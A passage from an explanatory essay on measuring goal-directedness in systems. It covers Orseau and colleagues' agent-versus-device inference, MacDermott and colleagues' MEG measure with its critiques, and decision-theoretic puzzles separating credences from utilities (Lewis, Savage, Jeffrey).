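| 64 tiles of 16 squares each | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| Cheese or no cheese | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Squares, weighted by how often an aimless mouse would end up on them | 1/16, say | 4 bits |

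The last row uses a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing in particular. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adopts this version because we can't count outcomes when there are infinitely many. A score of two bits means the default chance of an outcome at least this good was one in four.

A reader of that post tested the idea by comparing getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in the desert. If we count possible worlds equally, both take the same optimisation power, though the desert taco is much harder to get. A default distribution that makes desert tacos rare corrects this, but someone has to decide how rare they are. The reader thought this decision was nearly the whole problem.

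Optimisation power also doesn't depend on how the system got its result. The same reader imagined two buttons, one that delivers a taco and one that delivers the best possible world. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the second scores far higher on this measure.

Since the measure uses only a ranking, it also gives the second-best of three outcomes the same score whether that outcome is almost perfect or almost worthless. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two ways to include utilities. One gives a different score if we double every utility, and the other does if we add a terrible outcome that can never occur. Neither change should affect the score, because the agent would still make the same choices.

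Yudkowsky meant optimisation power to serve as evidence of an optimiser. The less likely a result would be without an optimiser, the more strongly it suggests one. A commenter objected that Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the behaviour if the system does have a goal. For example, if any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though a result at least this good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

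We also need evidence for the ranking, since any result fits some ranking, as with the twitching robot. Yudkowsky proposed that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of what happens by more than the statement adds. He also required that no description without a mind be shorter overall.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned these requirements into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid of walls and corridors containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon, and calculated whether an agent or a device better explained the triangle's path.

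Their devices react to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations, and a device has a rule for each. That allows 4²⁴ devices, or about 280 trillion, before allowing for occasional errors. Their agents want to reach one of the four balloons and take the best available move towards it, also with occasional errors.

An observer doesn't know which device or which goal is the right one. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over all of them. For each goal and each rate of error, they calculate the probability of the recorded moves, and the average is the probability of the path given an agent. They do the same for devices. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

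P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Averaging prevents devices from winning automatically. One of the 280 trillion devices may well fit a short path perfectly, but it contributes very little to the average.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, in *nats* (one bit is 0.69 nats). Lower figures are better, and a difference of d nats corresponds to odds of eᵈ to 1.

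| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Nearly 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Over 900 to 1 for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The slow route to the blue balloon is better evidence that the triangle is an agent than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy path to it contains many moves that make sense only if the triangle is heading there.

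The odds only compare the two descriptions, and both may be poor. Someone who gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 on the random path, which is better than both the device and agent descriptions. On the circular path this guesser would score 34.7, so attributing a goal to the circling triangle predicts its moves less well than treating every move as equally likely.

People sometimes change their minds, as Baker and colleagues found when they asked observers about moving dots. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it, and goes to the green one. An agent with a fixed goal explains this path much worse than a device does, at 92.1 nats against 64.5. They then used a *switching prior*, under which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This lowered the agent's figure to 30.3 nats, so the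 result changed from strongly favouring a device to strongly favouring an agent.

An observer who allows the goal to change could explain any path, but each change carries a penalty. At step 30, the penalty for switching to another of the four goals is about 4.8 nats. Predicting a move with certainty instead of guessing among four gains 1.4 nats, so a new goal has to explain about four more moves to make up for the penalty. An observer who assumes a new goal for every turn will therefore score worse than one who assumes a single new goal for a long detour.

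### How far does the verdict depend on the rivals?

The devices in this experiment can't observe their position. A device that could observe it might store the whole route to the balloon and so compete better with the agent. To avoid choosing the rivals by hand, Orseau and colleagues consider using all computer programs, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length.

This creates a new difficulty, because a long enough program can contain a planner and a goal, and so count as a device while behaving exactly like an agent. Describing this program takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the agent, because the planner must be included. The agent description's advantage can't exceed that number, however long we watch.

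We can penalise programs that take a long time to run, which puts devices that plan at a disadvantage. But the comparison doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's utility function. That is reasonable, but we can't infer from the triangle's behaviour that two is the right factor.

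Such choices matter most in close cases. An observer who initially thought agents were a thousand times more likely than devices would still conclude, at odds of nearly 300,000 to 1, that the circling triangle is a device, but would conclude that the random triangle is an agent.

Simon McGregor, who worked on the 2018 paper, has since questioned whether agents and devices form separate classes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for every deterministic policy, there is some environment and success condition for which it is the only optimal policy. Every deterministic device is therefore a perfect agent for some task, much as every policy maximises a trivial utility function. This rules out a sharp boundary based on behaviour alone, but we can still ask which description is shorter or predicts better.

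### What does a goal predict?

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does, without a comparison to devices. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

To calculate it, we have to know what "the mouse wants cheese" predicts. A single wrong turn would refute the prediction that the mouse always goes to the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. They consider each expected utility that a policy could achieve and, for each one, choose the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random one. A less random policy would include some further regularity that the goal doesn't explain.

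For a single decision, these policies have the form

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

In the two-way grid, moving towards the cheese is worth +1 and moving away is worth −1, so the formula gives e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β) as the probability of moving towards it. We then find the β that best predicts the moves of the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The table gives the average natural logarithm of the probability that each β assigns to the mouse's actual moves.

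| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Average log probability | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.47 | 0.95 | −0.64 | 0.05 |
| Infinite | 1 | −∞ | −∞ |

The best prediction is naturally 0.8, and its average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy 0.8, as if that were its expected utility, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.) A mouse that never misses the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

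Of the two mice from the beginning, the one that succeeds six times in ten has a MEG of only 0.02, about a tenth of the other's. Over 50 trials, the better mouse's moves would typically favour the goal over pure chance as an explanation by about 15,000 to 1, and the worse mouse's by less than 3 to 1.

A mouse that always goes left has a MEG of 0 with respect to cheese. Its moves are perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict them.

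### What the score does and does not distinguish

MacDermott and colleagues prove three results about MEG:

- *Invariance*: multiplying every utility by the same number (other than zero), or adding the same number to each, leaves MEG unchanged.
- *Bounds*: MEG is never negative. It is 0 if the system acts at random, and it reaches its maximum if the system follows a policy that is the only best one. The maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions.
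- *Causal influence*: MEG is 0 for any utility function that the system's actions can't affect.

Invariance solves the problem that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* could not solve. Suppose we fixed β at 1 for a mouse that always gets the cheese. With utilities of +1 and −1, the average log probability would be −0.13, and with +2 and −2 it would be −0.018. The mouse would seem to want cheese more just because we had used larger numbers. Under MEG, the best β halves when the utilities double, so the prediction stays the same.

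The bounds allow much higher scores on longer tasks. A hundred choices among four moves allow up to 138.6 nats, 200 times the maximum for the mouse's one choice between two. A high score therefore means that the behaviour contains a lot of evidence for the goal, but a system with a high score on a long task may pursue its goal no more single-mindedly than one with a lower score on a shorter task.

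MEG also stays the same when we multiply the utility function by a negative number, so a mouse that always runs *away* from cheese gets the full 0.69 for the goal of obtaining it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be one. But anyone using MEG to find out what a system wants also needs to know whether it seeks or avoids the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

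MEG also can't distinguish a mouse that misses the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell from one that misses it because it isn't very interested. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow.

### Which variables should we include?

So far we have assumed that the mouse's goal is cheese. If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables, consider every utility function that depends on them, and take the highest MEG. For the single variable "got the cheese or not", there are only three such functions if we ignore scale: one that is higher with the cheese, one that is higher without it, and one that is the same either way.

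The result depends heavily on which variables we include. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese but the full 0.69 for its own position. If we include a system's own actions, every policy that doesn't involve chance gets the maximum score, which is the problem of the trivial utility function again. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. They avoid the problem by leaving out the actions.

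Leaving out too many variables is also risky. If a content recommender is trying to change its users' political views and we measure only how long they watch, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness in a particular set of variables, so a low score may mean that we chose the wrong ones.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that an agent's MEG is at least as high for a means as for an end, if its actions affect the end only through that means. For example, if a mouse can satisfy its hunger only by getting the cheese, its MEG with respect to the cheese is at least as high as its MEG with respect to hunger. We can therefore detect a distant goal by looking at the steps towards it. As they put it, an agent with goals for next week must also have goals for tomorrow. But a high score for cheese can't show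 whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake.

### At the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The agent receives +10 for being on the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The experimenters calculated MEG both for this reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

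One experiment gradually increased the share of the agent's actions that were random. When a tenth of its actions were random, MEG was 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best function found. When half were random, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and when nine-tenths were random, both were close to 0. A measure of goal-directedness should fall in this way, since nearly random behaviour doesn't fit any goal.

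The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more surprising, because the agent followed the real reward nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that, under MEG, an optimiser should make costly mistakes less often than harmless ones. This agent's random actions were as likely to take it towards the cliff as anywhere else, so it looked like a poor optimiser of the real reward. A utility function fitted to its behaviour could treat the cliff as less dangerous.

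In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the experimenters made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward fell by about half, though it rose slightly at the last step. When more policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The other score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's route better than the real reward does. So the goal with the highest MEG may be narrower than the one the designers gave the system.

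The search was meant to find the function with the highest score, but with one goal square, the best function it found scores lower than the real reward. The search adjusts the neural network step by step and can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

MEG also has practical limits. To calculate it, we must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. This may be impossible in practice for large environments. And since MEG covers only the situations a policy gets into, two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores if that move leads to different situations.

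### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that these difficulties go deeper, and they make their case with variations on the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin by removing the cheese. Every policy then does equally well, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. MEG is 0 for both, by the result on causal influence. They point out that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so by this measure all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese.

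A score of 0 is the right measure of the evidence if we consider only whether the mouse gets cheese. But a mouse that searches each corner in turn and never returns to one it has checked may well be looking for cheese. MEG does not detect this because it calculates expected utility from the real grid, where there is no cheese. We could instead calculate it for a grid in which each corner might contain cheese, as the mouse may believe. The systematic search would then score well, but we would have attributed a belief to the mouse as well as a goal.

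Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If we consider only whether the mouse ends up inside, its choice makes no difference and MEG is again 0. If we also record how soon it gets there, and one direction is quicker, its choice does make a difference and MEG may be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly conclude that whether the mouse is trying to reach the black hole depends on how we describe the situation.

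Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of *granularity* concerns goals that differ only in detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In general, we can add a condition to a goal's description and ask which of the two goals the system has. If both predict the same behaviour in the environment we are studying, MEG gives them the same score. They think it is impractical to define goals precisely enough to avoid this outside toy examples.

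We can settle some of these questions by choosing an environment in which the two goals predict different behaviour. Arghal and colleagues did this with their language model agent, which had to reach a goal square. They added a key to the grid but no door for it to open. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of the agent's mistakes were moves towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal square, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

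"Reach the goal square" doesn't favour either path, but "reach the goal square, preferably by way of a key" favours the path with the key. If the agent would otherwise have chosen each path half the time, the longer description improves the prediction of its choice by about 0.06 nats. This small gain shows that we can measure whether an added condition improves prediction, but only for conditions that we have thought to test.

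Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and they move at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the method works only on diagrams without loops. The mice may also be competing. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can be used to calculate what each should do, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

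The loop is easy to remove. A mouse can respond only to what the other has already done, so we can draw a separate decision for each moment and let each depend on earlier ones. We can then hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat that mouse as part of the environment, and measure the other's MEG. The bluffing problem remains, because the right policy for one mouse depends on what it believes about the other, including what it believes the other believes about it. That makes MEG hard to calculate for systems that reason about each other, but as Rajcic and Søgaard themselves point out, it doesn't show that those systems have no goals.

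### Is the measurement objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They accept that the measures may still be useful tools if people state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

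In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that any measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer must make first. To say whether a thermostat is an agent, we must decide where the thermostat ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They regard each choice as arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

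One possible answer to this objection is that speed also depends on a choice, namely the reference frame. A car's speed is 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its driver, and any observer can check both facts. Similarly, once we fix the mouse's environment, its available actions and the variable "got the cheese or not", everyone who does the calculation gets an MEG of 0.19. Like speed, goal-directedness is objective in the sense that people who make the same choices get the same answer, though not in the sense that measuring it involves no choices.

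The comparison with speed has a weakness, though, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but we have no general rule for converting a MEG score from one set of variables to another. Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't change the score, and a means scores at least as high as the end it serves. Beyond such special cases, we can infer little about the score for one set of variables from the score for another.

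Calling the choices arbitrary is also too strong. If one observer describes the mouse in terms of its position and another in terms of cheese, they can move the cheese and see whose predictions are more accurate. Someone who wants to predict the mouse's behaviour then has a reason to prefer one description. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no such thing as *the* goal-directedness of a mouse. But we can measure how much a particular goal helps to predict a particular policy in a particular environment, and people who disagree about the result can test it.

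## How does a goal differ from a probability in expected utility?

To explain why a mouse searches an empty grid, we have to attribute a belief to it as well as a goal. Expected utility theory represents the belief with credences and the goal with a utility function. Both use numbers, and for the simplest goals the two kinds of number are almost indistinguishable.

### A goal as a special utility function

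Suppose that every outcome in the target has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. In the sum that defines expected utility, each state in which the action reaches the target then contributes its credence, and each other state contributes nothing:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s) = P(a reaches the target)

An agent with this utility function maximises expected utility by choosing the action most likely to reach the target. If the mouse has credence 0.7 that the cheese is on the left, going left has an expected utility of 0.7 and going right has 0.3. The earlier utilities of +1 and −1 rank the two actions the same way, on a different scale.

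Knowing an agent's target is not enough to predict its choice when there is a second-best outcome. Suppose two mice can each choose between a 60 per cent chance of cheese and a certain biscuit, and both give cheese a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. The first mouse gives the biscuit a utility of 0, so it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.6. The second gives the biscuit a utility of 0.7, so it takes the biscuit. Both mice want cheese, but that fact predicts only the first mouse's choice.

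Like the traveller's utility for Bangkok, the mouse's utility of 0.7 for a biscuit can be read as a probability, the chance of cheese it would accept in exchange. If we imagine each biscuit as a lottery ticket with a 70 per cent chance of cheese, the second mouse would again be maximising its probability of getting cheese. This works for any utility function with a best and a worst outcome. But if the cheese turns out to be on the left only half the time, a credence of 0.7 was too high, whereas no count of cheeses or biscuits could show that a utility of 0.7 was too high.

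### A success signal that the agent never sees

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, model goals and beliefs using the probability of success. They assume that an observer knows a system's whole policy, meaning what it would do after any sequence of observations. The observer looks for a *teleo-environment* that makes sense of the policy. This is an imagined environment that takes the system's action at each step and returns an observation and a signal, either "success" or "nothing". A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to produce success at least once. The system never receives the signal, so it may keep trying after it has succeeded.

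A teleo-environment represents a belief and a goal in a single object, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. If a mouse goes left, an observer could attribute to it a teleo-environment where the cheese is on the left and success means eating it, or one where the cheese is on the right and success means avoiding it. Going left is optimal in both, so both attributions are permissible. McGregor and colleagues welcome this result because they follow Dennett in treating the intentional stance as an observer's choice.

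The success signal can be random, so the model can represent graded utilities in a single choice. For example, eating a biscuit might produce success with probability 0.7. Over several steps, though, the model differs from ordinary reward. Eating two biscuits gives a 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 chance of at least one success, whereas adding their utilities gives 1.4. McGregor and colleagues therefore expect a reward-based version of their theory to look somewhat different.

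Their most surprising result concerns learning. Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to room X, or fails and leads to room Y. The rooms look identical. Lever A brings a second success in room X, and lever B brings a first success in room Y. An agent that updates its credences by Bayes' rule is 90 per cent sure it is in X, but it should pull lever B, because a second success would add nothing and B raises the probability of at least one success from 0.9 to 1.

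We can describe this agent in two ways. In one, it updates both on what it has observed and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, so it acts as if it were certainly in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering* and prove that an optimal policy can always be described this way after each step. In the other, the agent updates only on its observations and believes that it is probably in X, but has a goal that it can achieve only once. Both descriptions fit its choice of lever, so the belief we attribute to it depends on the goal we attribute to it.

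McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy involving chance is never the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies it mixes must all do equally well. This changes if the agent's memory is limited. For example, a mouse might pass two identical junctions, with cheese down the second turning, and be unable to remember whether it has already passed one. If it always turns, it takes the wrong turning, and if it never turns, it walks past the cheese. If it turns with probability p, it gets the cheese with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = ½, so turning at random is the single best policy available to it. McGregor and colleagues use a similar puzzle about an absent-minded driver, and show that no attributed mental state for the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

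The model shows which attributions are consistent with a policy, but not how useful each one is. For example, any deterministic policy is consistent with the agent believing that it will have no chance of success if it ever acts differently. The model also doesn't distinguish between believing that a jar holds seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues suspect that any account of which attributions are helpful will have to include limits on an agent's thinking.

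### What an agent expects and what it favours

A credence represents what an agent expects, and a utility represents what it favours. Philosophers often explain this difference in terms of *direction of fit*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs as having a mind-to-world direction of fit and desires as having a world-to-mind direction.

The idea goes back to an example by Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain exactly the same words, but if both include butter and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in the shopping and the detective's is in the record. A thermostat has a similar pair of numbers, the thermometer reading and the dial setting. We repair the thermometer if its reading doesn't match the room's temperature, whereas the heating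 changes the room's temperature to match the dial.

The difference is harder to state without metaphors or talk of mistakes. Michael Smith proposed that when someone sees rain, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear, while a desire for dry weather tends to persist and dispose the person to do something about it. But desires sometimes change to fit the facts too. Amartya Sen suggested that some women were content with fairly poor health because they knew that health care was harder for them to get than for men. *In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken, 2008) concludes that the direction-of-fit metaphor is misleading and that philosophers should abandon it.

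In expected utility theory, when an agent learns E, its credence in each state changes from P(s) to P(s | E), and its utilities for fully described outcomes stay the same. Its evaluation of actions may still change. A walker who hears that the day will be dry no longer wants to carry an umbrella, although she wants to stay dry without carrying anything heavy as much as before. An agent's utilities can also change over time, but in the theory that isn't learning.

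### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

Some philosophers think that a belief can move people to act without a separate desire. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999) opens with an example that seems to support them. A philosophy department must choose between hiring Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis replies that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires move people just as warm ones do.

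He then turned the opposing view into an equation. Let A be "Meane gets the job", and let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be "it would be good if Meane got the job". According to the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*, a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as it believes Å:

V(A) = P(Å)

V(A) is the strength of the agent's desire for A, from 0 to 1. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) emphasise that Å must be the same proposition for every rational agent, whatever that agent's credences and desires.

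*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) gives a short version of Lewis's argument against equating how much an agent desires A with P(Å). The argument assumes *Invariance*, the principle that learning that A is true does not change how much the agent desires A. If the equation holds both before and after the agent learns A, then P(Å | A) must equal P(Å), so A and Å must be independent. But ordinary learning can destroy their independence, and the agent then can't satisfy the equation.

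Suppose you give A and Å a probability of ½ each and treat them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼. A colleague who is never wrong tells you that the department only rejects people it would have been good to hire. This rules out the case in which Meane is rejected and hiring him would not have been good, so the other three cases now have a probability of ⅓ each. Å is true in two of them, so P(Å) = ⅔. A is also true in two, but Å is true in only one of those, so P(Å | A) = ½. According to the equation, your desire for Meane to get the job is now ⅔ and will fall to ½ if you learn that he got it, which contradicts Invariance.

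One group of replies rejects Invariance. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that Invariance conflicts with the usual form of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Suppose surviving the day is worth 100 and dying is worth 0. Someone who gives survival a probability of 0.5 already expects 50, so news of survival is worth +50. Someone who gives it 0.99 expects 99, so the same news is worth only +1, while news of death is worth −99. To someone certain of surviving, news of survival is worth nothing. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, likewise argues that Lewis's argument depends on a false assumption.

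This reply depends on where we put the zero. If we give each completely described world a fixed value, as the 100 and 0 did, survival is worth 100 however likely it is, and Invariance holds. Invariance fails only when we measure value from what the agent already expects. The 2015 paper also traces the failure to this choice of zero, but argues that defenders of Desire-as-Belief can make that choice. Lewis thought they couldn't, because a complete description of a world includes the facts about what is good in it, which leaves nothing for the agent's opinions to change. The paper answers that such a description would have to include a statement about its own goodness, and that nobody has to accept such statements.

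The same paper still rejects the simple equation, for a different reason. Your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard, and you are 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann. By the equation, your desire to save her is 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, so your desire to save both should be about 1.9, but no credence can be higher than 1. How sure we are that something is good doesn't measure how good it is.

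Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed, as a repair, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If you think there is a 0.95 probability that saving Ann has a goodness of 10, and a 0.05 probability that it has a goodness of 0, your desire to save her is 9.5, and your desire to save both can be 19. This is consistent with decision theory. But the 10 is a degree of goodness, not a probability, and it plays the same role in the calculation as a utility.

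Bradley and List keep the original equation by separating facts from values. If an agent treats them as independent and learns only facts, the equation and Invariance can both hold for factual propositions. Your colleague's remark isn't purely factual, because it connects whom the department rejects with whom it would be good to hire. When evidence connects facts with values, Bradley and List think we have no reason to expect Invariance.

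Hájek and Pettit instead allow Å to be a different proposition for agents in different states of mind, as it would be if "good" meant something like "what I would want on reflection". Then Å can change whenever the agent's credences do, and Lewis's argument doesn't apply. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because we can nearly always find some proposition whose probability matches a given desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply works even if it is easy, and that several respectable theories of ethics make goodness depend on the agent. But a proposition chosen afterwards to match the desire doesn't help an observer predict behaviour, just as the utility function we fitted to the twitching robot didn't.

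Lewis's argument is therefore less decisive than it looks, but none of these replies lets an observer do without utilities in general. Broome's repair puts graded values back into the calculation, Hájek and Pettit's reply needs a proposition that varies with the agent, and Bradley and List's reply applies only to agents who treat facts and values as independent.

### Two explanations of the same umbrella

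Even if an agent's credences and utilities are distinct, an observer of its choices may be unable to separate them. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella. The table gives two descriptions of her.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First description:** credence | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Utility with umbrella | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Utility without | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| **Second description:** credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
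| Utility with umbrella | 2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Utility without | 0 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The two descriptions give identical expected utilities. In the first, she thinks rain is unlikely but cares a lot about what happens to her if it rains. In the second, she thinks rain is as likely as not but cares less about that outcome.

We can do this for any agent. Replace the credences P with any others, P′, that are also above zero in every state, and change the utilities to compensate:

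u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × P(s) ÷ P′(s)

Then P′(s) × u′(a, s) = P(s) × u(a, s) in every state, so each action has the same expected utility as before. In the table, the method multiplies the utilities for rain by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and those for dry weather by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. It requires *state-dependent utility*, meaning that an outcome's value may depend on the state the agent is in.

Offering her bets doesn't help to tell the two descriptions apart, because both can give a bet the same expected utility. If the first description puts the probability of rain at 0.2 and gives winning £10 in the rain a utility of 10, a bet that pays £10 if it rains has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. In the second description, the probability of rain is 0.5 and the same £10 has a utility of 4, so the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

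Watching her learn doesn't help us choose between the descriptions either, if all we know is how she interprets the evidence. Suppose she hears a forecast of rain that is four times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. Her credence in rain rises to 0.5 in the first description and to 0.8 in the second. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is now 4 in the first, against 2 for leaving it, and 2.56 against 1.28 in the second. Every expected utility in the second description is 0.64 times the one in the first, so the two descriptions still predict the same choices.

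We can tell the two descriptions apart if we know more about her beliefs. Suppose she trusts a forecaster completely, and the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent. Under the first description, her credence stays at 0.2 and she takes the umbrella. Under the second, her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4.24 and going without it is worth 5.12, so she leaves it at home. But to run this test, we must already know that her credence will follow the forecast.

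### How Savage obtained a single credence

Leonard Savage's axioms avoid this problem by restricting how preferences can vary between states. *Context-dependent Utilities* summarises his theorem as showing that preferences that satisfy the axioms determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The method relies on *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. To find the walker's credence in rain, we offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100. If she is indifferent when 20 of the balls are red, her credence in rain is 0.2. This assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains.

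Savage's axioms exclude some violations of this assumption. One axiom, P4, requires that the event an agent prefers to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. Someone who would rather bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella, but on no rain when the prize is sunglasses, violates P4. Wakker and Zank (1999) show in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* that dropping P4 leaves a theory in which utilities may depend on the state.

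But P4 doesn't exclude every kind of dependence. If rain multiplies the value of every prize by 0.4 and dry weather multiplies it by 1.6, she still prefers to bet on the same event whatever the prize, and she satisfies all of Savage's axioms. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane objected that Savage's credence is therefore unique only if we first decide which prizes have the same value in every state.

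Exchange rates show why that decision isn't obvious. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next week, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If we assume a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in each is ½. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, since these are the same prizes. If we assume a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in the first case is ⅔. Her choices satisfy the axioms either way, and we can't work out from them which currency to use.

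*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. Even if a person has precise credences and chooses as Savage requires, we can't tell from her choices whether Savage's probabilities match her credences.

### Preferences over how the world is

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the main theorem, starts from preferences between propositions and doesn't use constant acts. An agent can therefore prefer the news that it will rain to the news that it won't. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

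This theory doesn't determine a unique credence either. Hájek and Pettit note that the agent's preferences fix its value function only up to a *fractional linear transformation*, and that several probability functions represent the same agent equally well. Put the zero of V at what the agent already expects, choose a number c, and define

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A))

V′(A) = V(A) ÷ (1 + cV(A))

The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the average of V over all possibilities is 0. The new probability times V′ equals P × V, so V′ is still an average weighted by the new probabilities. As long as 1 + cV is positive everywhere, V′ increases whenever V does, so it ranks all propositions in the same order.

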